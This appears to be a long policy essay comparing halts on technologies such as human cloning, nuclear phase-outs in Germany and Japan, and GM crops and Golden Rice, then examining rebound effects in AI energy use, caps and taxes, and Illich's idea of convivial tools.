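In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had put the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg with its own nucleus removed, and needed 277 attempts to get one lamb. Two fertility doctors and a religious sect then promised to clone a child, wherever they had to go. The scientists who made Dolly publicly opposed ever using the technique on people.

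Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, including Britain in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The ban isn't complete, since the United States has no federal law against it, and it has no end date or condition under which cloning could begin. It has still held for more than 25 years. The Raëlian sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, so technical difficulty alone probably no longer explains the restraint.

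The ban was narrow. Scientists could go on cloning livestock, and in some countries they could also clone human embryos to obtain stem cells for medical research. De Saille and Medvecky argue that agreeing to rule out one use allowed the rest of the field to continue under strict control. Few people lost anything because of the ban, since most infertile couples can use IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption, and hardly any company expected to make money from cloned babies.

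### Animal experiments in the European Union

Directive 2010/63/EU, which member states have had to apply since January 2013, restricts animal experiments without stopping them. (De Saille and Medvecky give it the wrong number.) It is based on the "3Rs", which are to replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to lessen the animals' suffering. Researchers need official approval for each project, and can't use animals if a recognised alternative would give the result. The stated aim is to replace animals completely as soon as science allows, but the directive sets no deadline.

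De Saille and Medvecky call the EU directive on animal research "controlled degrowth" in the use of animals. Some scientists had feared that researchers would move their work abroad. De Saille and Medvecky think the law instead created openings for tissue culture and other methods, but their evidence is an article in the EU's own research magazine. Scientists were also developing these methods for other reasons, such as cost and the poor match between mice and people. A better test would compare animal use in Europe with what it would have been without the directive, but de Saille and Medvecky cite no such comparison. European laboratories still use millions of animals a year.

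### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project on cooling the planet by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2011 its engineers planned to raise a one-kilometre hose on a balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a small amount of water through it to see how the hose behaved in the wind. The water was very unlikely to harm anyone.

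The research council that paid for the project had built in a stage gate, where an independent panel had to approve the next step. Phil Macnaghten, who helped define responsible innovation, chaired the panel. In September 2011 the council postponed the test so that the team could consult more people, while campaign groups called for it to be scrapped. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

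De Saille and Medvecky report that the SPICE test stopped because of public unease or because of patents, "depending upon who is telling the story". The two main reasons Watson gave were the lack of rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest, because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar device. Campaigners' objections clearly mattered to the postponement. But when Nick Pidgeon and colleagues held public workshops, most participants were willing to let the test go ahead, even though few felt comfortable with the technology. The patent and the lack of rules therefore look like the better explanation for the final decision. If so, the stage gate was useful because it gave people time to notice a private interest in a public experiment, but SPICE is a weak example of researchers stopping because they judged the work too dangerous.

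Richard Jones described a wider dilemma on Soft Machines, which is that research on cooling the planet might be worth doing in case people need it, but might also weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Stopping careful researchers doesn't resolve this, because others can go ahead without them. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more. Mexico's government then said it would ban such experiments.

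### Germany's nuclear phase-out

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had planned to close all of Germany's reactors by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government later pushed the last closures into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline almost at once, and by May it had returned to the 2022 deadline (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). It set no condition under which a reactor could restart. The last three closed in April 2023.

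Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019, along with electricity demand, weather and fuel prices. He used the model to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. On average, the phase-out removed 56 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, about 40% of the nuclear output Germany would otherwise have had. Coal replaced roughly two-fifths of the lost electricity, wind and solar about a quarter, net imports about a quarter, and gas and oil the rest.

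Burning more coal put more soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into the air. Using the plants' reported emissions, Jarvis estimated about 700 extra deaths a year, or some 6,000 by the end of 2019. A second method, based on readings from air-quality monitors, gave about 370 a year. The phase-out cost Germany about €3 billion a year in total:

| Item | Billion euros a year |
|---|---|
| Higher cost of producing and importing electricity | 1.2 |
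| Deaths from air pollution, at €2.56 million each | 1.8 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.1 |
| Saving from less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |

Under other assumptions, the estimated cost of the phase-out ranged from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion, depending mostly on the value put on a life. The published paper, Jarvis (2022), *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. An early version put the cost at $12 billion and the deaths at 1,100 a year, and both figures still appear in the conclusion of Jarvis's thesis chapter.

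These totals leave out the extra carbon dioxide, about 23 million tonnes a year. The EU caps emissions from power stations, so Jarvis assumed that other countries emitted less to keep the total under the cap. That is only partly right, because the EU now cancels some surplus permits, and the extra German emissions left fewer permits to cancel.

The strongest objection is that the phase-out greatly sped up investment in wind and solar power, which also made them cheaper for the rest of the world. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* makes this argument and concludes that the claim that the phase-out raised emissions "does not seem valid". Jarvis had allowed for some of this by assuming that, because of the phase-out, Germany generated an extra 30 terawatt-hours a year from renewables by 2020. Doubling that figure removed most of the extra pollution, but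 the total cost barely changed because the additional turbines and panels were expensive. The estimate doesn't include any benefit to other countries from cheaper panels, which could be large.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble it before the phase-out. Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the blend's, but the gap narrowed as renewables grew and had disappeared by 2023. This supports both sides to some extent. Germany caught up, but the extra carbon dioxide it emitted in the meantime is still in the air, and the smoke killed people. Germany could also have built the same wind farms and closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones.

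Jarvis compared the cost with the risk of an accident. If the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer, the phase-out costs €63 billion, or roughly $70 billion. Estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident run from $330 billion to $750 billion, so closing the reactors early would pay for itself only if it avoided a 10% to 20% chance of an accident on that scale. The world's reactors had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years up to 2011. At that rate, the 170 reactor-years that Germany gave up carried a risk of about 2%. On these numbers the phase-out looks like a mistake, because it cost four to nine times as much as the expected accident damage it avoided, but a government that greatly feared a rare disaster could still have chosen it knowingly.

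Some estimates from the pro-nuclear side are much less careful. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, claims that the phase-out had added 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026 and led to 24,000 early deaths. The emissions figure works out at about 63 million tonnes a year, nearly three times Jarvis's figure, and implies that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost power. In *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024), Jan Emblemsvåg put the cost of Germany's energy transition at €696 billion and claimed that keeping the existing reactors would have saved about €600 billion. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues showed in *Critical response to the scientific article* that his total counts most of the spending on renewables twice, because it adds €309 billion of subsidies to the €387 billion that the subsidies helped to pay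 for.

### Japan's idle reactors

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors produced about 30% of its electricity. Japan then shut them down in stages, and by May 2012 none was running. The government let reactors restart only if they met new safety standards. Two restarted and ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015, and by the end of 2024 only 14 had.

Japan's power companies replaced nuclear power with imported gas, oil and coal, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year. They passed some of this on to customers, and bills rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Between 2011 and 2014 household electricity prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region and 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these differences to study the effects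 on health. They found that families used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter, and that very cold weather killed more people where electricity cost more. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths over four years in 21 large cities. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so the national figure would be more than 4,500.

Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projection of 130 eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute research brief on an earlier version of their paper, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation. The national estimate of 4,500 deaths from higher prices is still more than three times the combined total. But closing reactors could only prevent a future accident, so the Japanese government's decision depended on how many people such an accident would have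 killed, rather than on Fukushima's toll.

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the government's energy-saving campaigns and estimated a much higher figure, nearly 7,710 early deaths a year. Officials asked some regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15%, and told households to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans. He and Tanaka found that hot weather killed more people in prefectures with stricter targets. Higher prices explained only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use.

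The two studies disagree about when people died. Neidell and colleagues found extra deaths in the cold but not in the heat, and He and Tanaka think this is because the earlier study considered only prices. That is plausible, but 7,710 deaths is about 0.6% of the deaths in Japan each year, and an effect that small is hard to separate from the effects of other changes after the earthquake. If He and Tanaka are right, many of the deaths were avoidable even with the reactors shut down. The government could have asked offices and factories to save more, and told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

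### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, and in 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing it to its source. The EU passed those rules and resumed approvals in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay. But European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous.

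Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that the restrictions on GM crops cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year. They calculated how much farmers' margins would rise if they grew GM maize, soya, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever it paid. EU farm output was worth more than €300 billion a year, so the loss was at most about 0.3% of it. The estimate counts only crops that already existed, so it leaves out varieties that European companies never developed because they had no market at home.

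Europe's ban on growing GM crops didn't keep them out of its food chain, because European livestock eat large amounts of GM soya from North and South America. If growing it posed an environmental risk, Europe would have moved most of that risk abroad. A 2016 review by the American National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than other food.

### Golden Rice

Delays to Golden Rice may have led to deaths. Ordinary white rice contains no vitamin A, and children who eat little else can go blind or die of infections. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes that make rice grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The companies and universities that held patents agreed to let poor farmers use the technology for free. According to *From Golden Rice to Golden Diets*, no country approved cultivation until the Philippines did in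 July 2021, and sustained criticism undoubtedly contributed to the delay. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* reports that farmers there harvested about 100 tonnes before Greenpeace went to court to stop cultivation. In 2024 an appeals court revoked the permits until the government could show that it had met the safety requirements.

*From in planta Function to Vitamin-Rich Food Crops* cites calculations that Golden Rice could save more than 40,000 lives and over a million healthy years of life a year. Researchers start with the number of people harmed by vitamin A deficiency and estimate how much of that harm the rice would prevent. Their estimates depend heavily on how many people eat the rice and how well their bodies absorb the vitamin. In 2006, Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice would save nearly 40,000 lives a year in India under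 optimistic assumptions and about 5,500 under pessimistic ones.

In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to a decade of delay in approving Golden Rice. They calculated that the delay would make sense only if approval carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. They read this figure as a measure of the opposition's political power, but it could equally reflect ordinary bureaucratic caution.

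Some of the delay was technical rather than political. The first version of Golden Rice contained very little beta-carotene. *Genetically Modified Plants* cites a calculation by critics such as the Indian activist Vandana Shiva that an adult would have had to eat about 2.3 kg a day to get enough vitamin A. The critics were right about that version, and the scientists improved it. In the later version, 100 g of uncooked rice a day would give a child an estimated 30% to 40% of the recommended amount, according to *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering*. Breeders then needed more years to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow.

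*Enabling food system innovation* notes that it was also still uncertain how many people would plant, buy and eat Golden Rice. Meanwhile, vitamin A capsules and fortified foods had reached many of the children the rice was supposed to help, so each year of delay probably led to fewer deaths than the one before. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a review of the debate, found that one group of 17 articles based their case on preventable deaths without mentioning any concerns about the rice, and that one author called the delay a "silent holocaust". That phrase is unjustified, but even the pessimistic estimate for India would mean tens of thousands of deaths over a decade. Opponents haven't produced evidence of a danger serious enough to outweigh those deaths.

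### Why some halts went better than others

| Case | Who had to hold back | Money at stake | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Little at first | Other experiments, for seven months |
| Reproductive cloning | A few clinics and laboratories | Very little | IVF, donors, adoption |
| Animal experiments | All animal laboratories in the EU | Large, mainly in medicines | Tissue culture and other tests, where they work |
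| SPICE | One research team | A patent application | Models and laboratory work |
| German reactors | Four large companies | About €2 billion a year in sales | Coal, imports, wind and solar power |
| Japanese reactors | Regional power companies | Trillions of yen a year | Imported fuel, and less heating and cooling |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies and farmers | Up to €0.9 billion a year for farmers | Ordinary crops and imported GM feed |
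| Golden Rice | Public plant breeders | Little | Capsules, fortified food or nothing |

The result of slowing a technology depends most on what people use instead. People could easily do without cloned babies, and biologists had other experiments to run during their seven-month pause. But Germany still needed electricity when it gave up its reactors, so it burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. Even a government that feared nuclear accidents would have done better to close its coal plants first and its reactors last.

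How narrowly a restriction is targeted also matters. Berg and his colleagues singled out two kinds of experiment, and the ban on cloning covers one use of a technique. By contrast, Japan closed reactors in areas with little earthquake risk along with the rest. Opponents of GM crops treated rice meant to prevent blindness the same as maize meant to withstand weedkiller, although the risks and benefits were quite different.

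A stated end condition helped at Asilomar because the scientists who had called the halt also wanted to get back to work. It didn't help much in Europe, where governments got the labelling rules they had asked for and still didn't want genetically modified crops. Weak commercial interest makes a halt easy to start because nobody loses much, but it also means nobody with money has a reason to argue for ending it. Golden Rice might have reached farmers sooner if a large company had expected to profit from it.

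Having few actors makes it easier to reach agreement and harder for the work to move elsewhere. Germany imported more electricity and Europe imported GM feed, and a local pause on building data centres can likewise move them to the next county. The ban on cloning has held partly because it covers most of the places with the necessary skills.

These explanations rest on eight examples that people chose to support an argument, and the features overlap. Nearly all the successful halts came early, when few people depended on the technology, so it is hard to tell whether a narrow target or a clear end condition would have made a halt work for something as widely used as nuclear power.

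### Counting what never happened

People still talk about successful pauses such as Asilomar because scientists stopped, thought and carried on. The benefits that a halt prevents are harder to notice, because nobody can identify the child who would have kept her sight. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) makes a similar point about Germany. A nuclear accident is visible and frightening, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to one power station. In 2015, about 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out.

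The studies estimate what would have happened without the slowdown, and some have much better evidence for this than others. Researchers studying the German and Japanese shutdowns could observe reactors, prices and deaths before and after, and compare places that the closures affected differently. Jarvis's model predicted plants' yearly output well, though it was much less reliable hour by hour. The Golden Rice estimates have no such record, because no population has ever eaten the rice regularly. If a technology were stopped before anyone built it, researchers would have to guess both its benefits and its harms.

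Disasters that a halt prevents are also invisible. Jarvis valued the risk of accidents and the cost of waste at €3 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, within a published range of €1 to €4. Even at €30, the halt saved only about €2 billion a year, probably still less than it cost. But that value is an average over rare events, and two major accidents are too few to measure it precisely. Nobody has attempted a comparable estimate for recombinant DNA, so we can't say how many lives, if any, were saved by the seven-month pause before Asilomar.

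## Do efficiency gains reduce the resources AI uses?

Companies keep finding ways to do the same AI task with less energy, but people run more tasks when each one is cheaper, so AI's total use of electricity, water and metals can still grow. A government worried about that use may therefore face the same choice as Germany and Japan, which had to find electricity elsewhere or use less when they closed their reactors.

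### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes. If efficiency rises 1%, each task takes about 1% less energy. If people respond by running η% more tasks (η is the Greek letter eta), then

change in total energy use ≈ (η − 1)%

If η is 0, people don't increase their use and save the full 1%. If η is 0.3, they save 0.7% and lose the rest to rebound. At 1 the saving disappears, and above 1 total resource use grows, which is known as Jevons's paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more economical engines would not reduce Britain's coal consumption. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote, in a passage that *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes.

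Suppose a company runs a million AI tasks a day at 1 watt-hour each, using 1 megawatt-hour a day. Better chips and software then cut the energy per task tenfold, and the number of tasks rises thirtyfold. The company now uses 3 megawatt-hours a day. The shortcut above is too rough for changes this large. The exact rule is that energy use is multiplied by 10 to the power η − 1, where η is about 1.5 in this example.

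An η above 1 requires a lot of unmet demand. A household that buys an efficient fridge won't start running more fridges. Other costs can also hold use down. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on companies that use AI to check work, points out that cheaper checks may not lead to many more of them if the main expense is people's time for reviewing the results. It warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law.

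The formula covers only direct rebound, where people use more of the thing that became more efficient. They may also spend the money they save on something else, as with the cheaper phone and the flight. *Expert Assessment* (2025) adds that saved time can have a similar effect, as when a robot does the housework and its owner uses the free afternoon to travel.

Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford (2025) apply these ideas to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that both sides of the debate concentrate on the electricity and water that data centres use, and neglect how AI changes what people buy and do. They think better engineering alone can't guarantee a net saving, because the result also depends on business incentives, regulation and social habits. This is a good argument against relying on efficiency, but they don't estimate η. *The Economics of Digital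 Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that demand for AI rises more than proportionally when its price falls, but this result comes from a simulated market and so reflects the modellers' assumptions.

### Falling prices are not falling energy use

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen 13-fold a year. This average is based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for about four hundredths of a cent. That 750-fold drop is an extreme case, since the average rate would produce a drop of about 47-fold in the same time. According to Tom's Hardware's *The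 price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones.

The price of using AI covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity, so it can change while energy use stays the same. For example, it can fall because companies undercut one another. The International Energy Agency (IEA) (2026) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* that memory chips became about ten times more expensive between late 2024 and early 2026. The shortage raised the price of AI hardware, but the higher price didn't make a memory chip draw more power.

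*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that better algorithms account for only about a threefold improvement. The IEA says leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per unit of electricity each year. Together, these figures suggest that the energy needed for a given score falls about fourfold a year.

Other estimates of efficiency gains are higher. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold fall for its typical text prompt in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. These figures include gains from smaller models and better-used servers, and describe the tasks companies chose to measure.

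Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, according to the IEA. Drawing one kilowatt continuously for five years, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,500. A chip that only saved electricity would therefore barely lower the price of AI, and people would have little reason to use more of it. But the same advances also get more work out of each expensive chip, which lowers the price a great deal and is the main reason to expect a large rebound.

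### How much electricity AI uses

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA forecast that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double what they use now. AI facilities account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%.

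Computing capacity is growing faster than electricity use. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. At full power all year, it would use more than 8 terawatt-hours, nearly 2% of what all data centres used in 2025.

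These numbers are consistent with Jevons's paradox but don't establish it. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while energy per task fell tenfold, they did about 15 times as much work. If efficiency caused all of that growth, η was about 1.2. But the number of people using AI also roughly tripled, and many of the new users would have come anyway because the models had become more useful. If the work would have tripled without any efficiency gain, then efficiency caused only a fivefold increase, and η was about 0.7. In that case, AI's electricity use would have tripled without the gain instead of rising by half. Neither calculation is reliable, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the efficiency gains. Without them, companies might not have found enough chips or power to triple their work.

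People are also changing what they ask AI to do. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity to write a short answer, while an agent that reasons at length uses about 50 watt-hours on one task. If one in a hundred short answers were replaced by an agent task, average energy use per request would rise elevenfold, enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency. A person can read only so many answers a day, but agents can work without anyone waiting for them, so human attention does little to limit AI use.

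Ordinary chat uses very little electricity. Ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use. Most of the new capacity must be for other uses, such as training models, making video and running agents, and the companies have not published how they will divide it.

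The IEA's forecasts show how much depends on demand:

| Case | Data-centre use in 2030 (terawatt-hours) | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster uptake of AI | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Central forecast | 945 | 1,193 |
| Central forecast with extra efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| Slower uptake of AI | 833 | 942 |

Efficiency gains beyond those in the central forecast save 8% in 2030 and 15% in 2035. The central forecast already includes large gains, so these savings are only part of the effect of better technology. But the forecasters also assumed that demand stays the same when AI becomes more efficient, so any further rebound would make the savings smaller. The gap between fast and slow uptake in 2035 is nearly four times as large as that year's saving.

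### Carbon, water and hardware

Carbon emissions from data centres will rise about 70% by 2030, according to the IEA figures in Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. They will rise less than electricity use because some of the new power is clean. In 2030, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centres, coal about half of it for Chinese ones, and renewables nearly 70% for data centres in the European Union. In April, the IEA expected data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be less than 1% of this year's fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes.

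Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and the power stations that supply them use it too. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put the total, including chip factories, at about 560 billion litres a year, which is about 0.01% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water people withdraw annually. This use matters mainly in dry places, where a few large sites can strain the local supply. Saving energy can make the strain worse, because evaporating water usually takes less electricity than running chillers.

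Efficiency also conflicts with making hardware last. If chips improve by 35% a year, a new one does over three times as much work per unit of electricity as one bought four years earlier, so a company short of power has good reason to replace chips that still work. This reverses Daly's example of cars that last twice as long, because the company saves energy by replacing its machines sooner, which requires more mining and manufacturing. Leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory in 2023, and the IEA expects more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of this memory takes about three times as much silicon to make as ordinary memory.

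In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that poorer countries bear much of the burden of mining and electronic waste, while a few companies in rich countries get most of the value. Estimates of energy per task don't cover mining, electronic waste or who gets the value.

### When efficiency kept up with demand

Data centres have already achieved something close to what optimists expect of AI, with computing growing much faster than electricity use. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in the world's data centres rose 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose about 6%. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports later estimates that workloads rose 340% between 2015 and 2022, while energy use rose 20–70%.

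Most of the saving came from moving work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large data centres, where many programs share each machine and cooling takes much less power. Companies can do this only once. The IEA says the average data centre now uses 1.38 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, so eliminating cooling and other overheads entirely would save only about 28% of that electricity. AI chips are still becoming more efficient, but more slowly as engineers run out of ways to shrink their parts. Software may have the most room left to improve, and it has produced some of the largest recent gains.

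The flat years show that efficiency can keep up with a very large rise in demand. There was surely still some rebound, because cheap computing encouraged people to stream more video and store more photographs. Without the efficiency gains, there would have been less computing, but it would probably have used much more electricity.

AI also uses a small share of the world's electricity. All data centres together used about 1.5% in 2025, and the IEA expects about 3% in 2030, with those focused on AI using roughly half of that. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the expected growth in demand, and the rest comes from factories, vehicles, air conditioners and other uses. In some places where data centres cluster, they use 20–30% of the electricity, which is why local opposition is stronger than the global figures suggest. Critics who present AI as a leading cause of climate change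 are exaggerating. They have a better argument about the future, because AI's electricity use would increase almost eightfold in five years if it kept growing by 50% a year, though the IEA expects growth to slow well before then.

### Energy that AI could save elsewhere

AI might save more energy than it uses. It can help control steel furnaces more precisely, heat only the occupied rooms in a building, and plan shorter routes for lorries. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses like these could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. This saving would be roughly three times the central forecast for data centres' energy use.

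Faster economic growth could reduce or reverse this gain. If AI raises world GDP by 1.3–3.8% by 2035, people will buy more goods and travel more. The IEA puts the extra energy demand at 6 to 19 exajoules:

| Effect on world energy demand in 2035 | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Data centres, from slow to fast uptake | about 3 to 6 |
| Extra demand from AI-driven growth | 6 to 19 |
| Savings if known uses of AI spread widely | about −14 |

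The IEA warns against simply adding these up, because the first line rests on data about server shipments and the other two are much more speculative. The range is so wide that the total could be positive or negative. Rich countries' energy use per head has fallen since the mid-2000s while their incomes rose, which supports the lower end of the range for growth, but poorer countries' energy use still rises with income.

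The estimate of savings comes from case studies and assumes that whole industries will do as well as the factories and buildings that tried AI first. This is probably optimistic, because early adopters often have better data and more skilled staff than later ones. High savings also require high adoption within ten years, and the IEA names regulation, missing digital equipment, distrust and lack of skills as obstacles. For example, rules that make electricity data openly available cover only about 10% of the world's electricity consumption. If the other effects were zero, industries would have to achieve about a third of the potential savings to offset everything data centres use in the central forecast.

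Rebound could reduce these savings too, and the estimate leaves it out. The IEA gives the example of people switching from buses and trains to self-driving cars. A farming expert quoted in *Expert Assessment* fears that AI will "supercharge" Jevons's paradox in agriculture, presumably because more profitable farms give farmers a reason to plough more land. Oil companies also use AI to find and extract oil, which can make fuel cheaper to produce even as AI saves fuel in other industries.

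### Caps, taxes and reporting duties

An efficiency standard limits the energy used for each task, while a cap limits the total. Suppose a country's data centres use 100 terawatt-hours a year, and the energy per task then halves while the number of tasks people want triples. Data centres would meet a standard that required this halving, but their energy use would rise to 150 terawatt-hours. Under a cap of 100, they could run only twice as many tasks as before. If companies had to buy permits for their share of the 100, they would give up the tasks they valued least. Greater efficiency would still let them run more tasks within the cap, but it would no longer affect the total energy used.

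Power shortages already act as an unplanned cap in some places. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many jurisdictions. If a company has a 100-megawatt connection and more customers than it can serve, it will use more efficient chips to sell more AI and still use all 100 megawatts.

O'Neill and colleagues favour caps on resources to curb what they call "systemic rebound", in which savings across the economy lead to more production overall. This is a reason to cap the whole economy's resource use and not just AI's, since a cap on data centres alone wouldn't limit the trips people take with the money and time AI saves them. An economy-wide carbon cap, like the one van den Bergh proposes, would cover a new data centre along with every other large emitter, and officials wouldn't have to judge whether electricity should go to AI or aluminium production. But a carbon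 cap doesn't limit the use of water or metals, and a cap in one country may just move the data centres to another.

If the energy needed for a given score keeps falling fourfold a year, companies under a fixed energy cap could do four times as much AI work each year as the year before. The cap would then limit AI's environmental damage without slowing AI much. A cap on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, would slow AI more, although better software would still get more out of each calculation. It would also give companies less reason to save electricity, because they could not use the savings to run more computers.

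A tax sets the price of a resource but leaves the total amount used uncertain. In principle, a government can cancel direct rebound by raising an energy tax in step with efficiency, so that the energy for each task never gets cheaper. That is imaginable for cars, whose efficiency improves a few percent a year, but for AI the tax would have to multiply several times over every year. AI companies would hardly notice a normal tax, because doubling the price of electricity would add only about 7% to the five-year cost of an AI data centre. An electricity tax would change the behaviour of smelters and households long before it changed that of AI companies. It would still raise money, and it would pay for some of the damage if the government set it to match the harm from pollution.

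A government can't enforce a cap on resource use without knowing who uses what, though reporting duties don't limit use directly. A 2023 EU law requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use. Most figures that AI companies publish voluntarily cover a single typical text prompt, and these are of little use for planning a power grid. Regulators would learn more from annual totals for electricity, water and new hardware, broken down by training, chat, video and agents. The IEA asks for more systematic disclosure but doesn't propose a cap. It recommends faster and better-planned grid connections, fair sharing of their costs, and wider use of AI to save energy.

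## What would degrowth mean for AI?

Caps and reporting duties deal with how much AI consumes, but advocates of degrowth also care about what a technology does to its users. An AI service whose data centres run entirely on wind power could still make its customers dependent on a company they have no say in.

### Convivial tools

This concern goes back to Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if people can control it and use it for their own purposes. He also counted institutions such as schools and hospitals as tools. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Convivial Technology* gives three tests based on his work. People should be able to use the tool without certified training, they should be free to decide whether and when to use it, and it should serve their purposes instead of someone else's.

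A bicycle passes all three. Driving a car requires a licence, a fuel industry and trained mechanics, and in many cities people can hardly get to work any other way. But a bicycle can stop being convivial. If a company rents out electric bicycles through an app, riders need a subscription and may not repair or alter the bicycle, and the company can profit from data about their journeys.

Illich's admirers disagree about computers. Some praised the internet for letting people learn from one another without teachers or officials. Illich came to stress meeting in person, and admirers who follow his later work argue that programmers decide in advance what users can do.

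A chatbot does better on the first test than almost any earlier software, because anyone who can type a question can use it. Whether it passes the second depends largely on the user's employer. The third is harder to pass, because the company that runs the chatbot can change the chatbot's behaviour or price at any time.

### A matrix for judging technologies

Vetter (2017), in *The Matrix of Convivial Technology*, turned Illich's idea into a checklist. She studied groups in Germany that were developing technologies such as open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets, and sorted the values that guided them into five dimensions. A technology can do well or badly on each dimension at four stages of its life (raw materials, production, use and infrastructure), which makes 20 boxes, each with pairs of opposites such as "elitist" and "open to anyone". The matrix produces no overall score. Vetter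 meant it mainly to help groups assess and discuss their own work.

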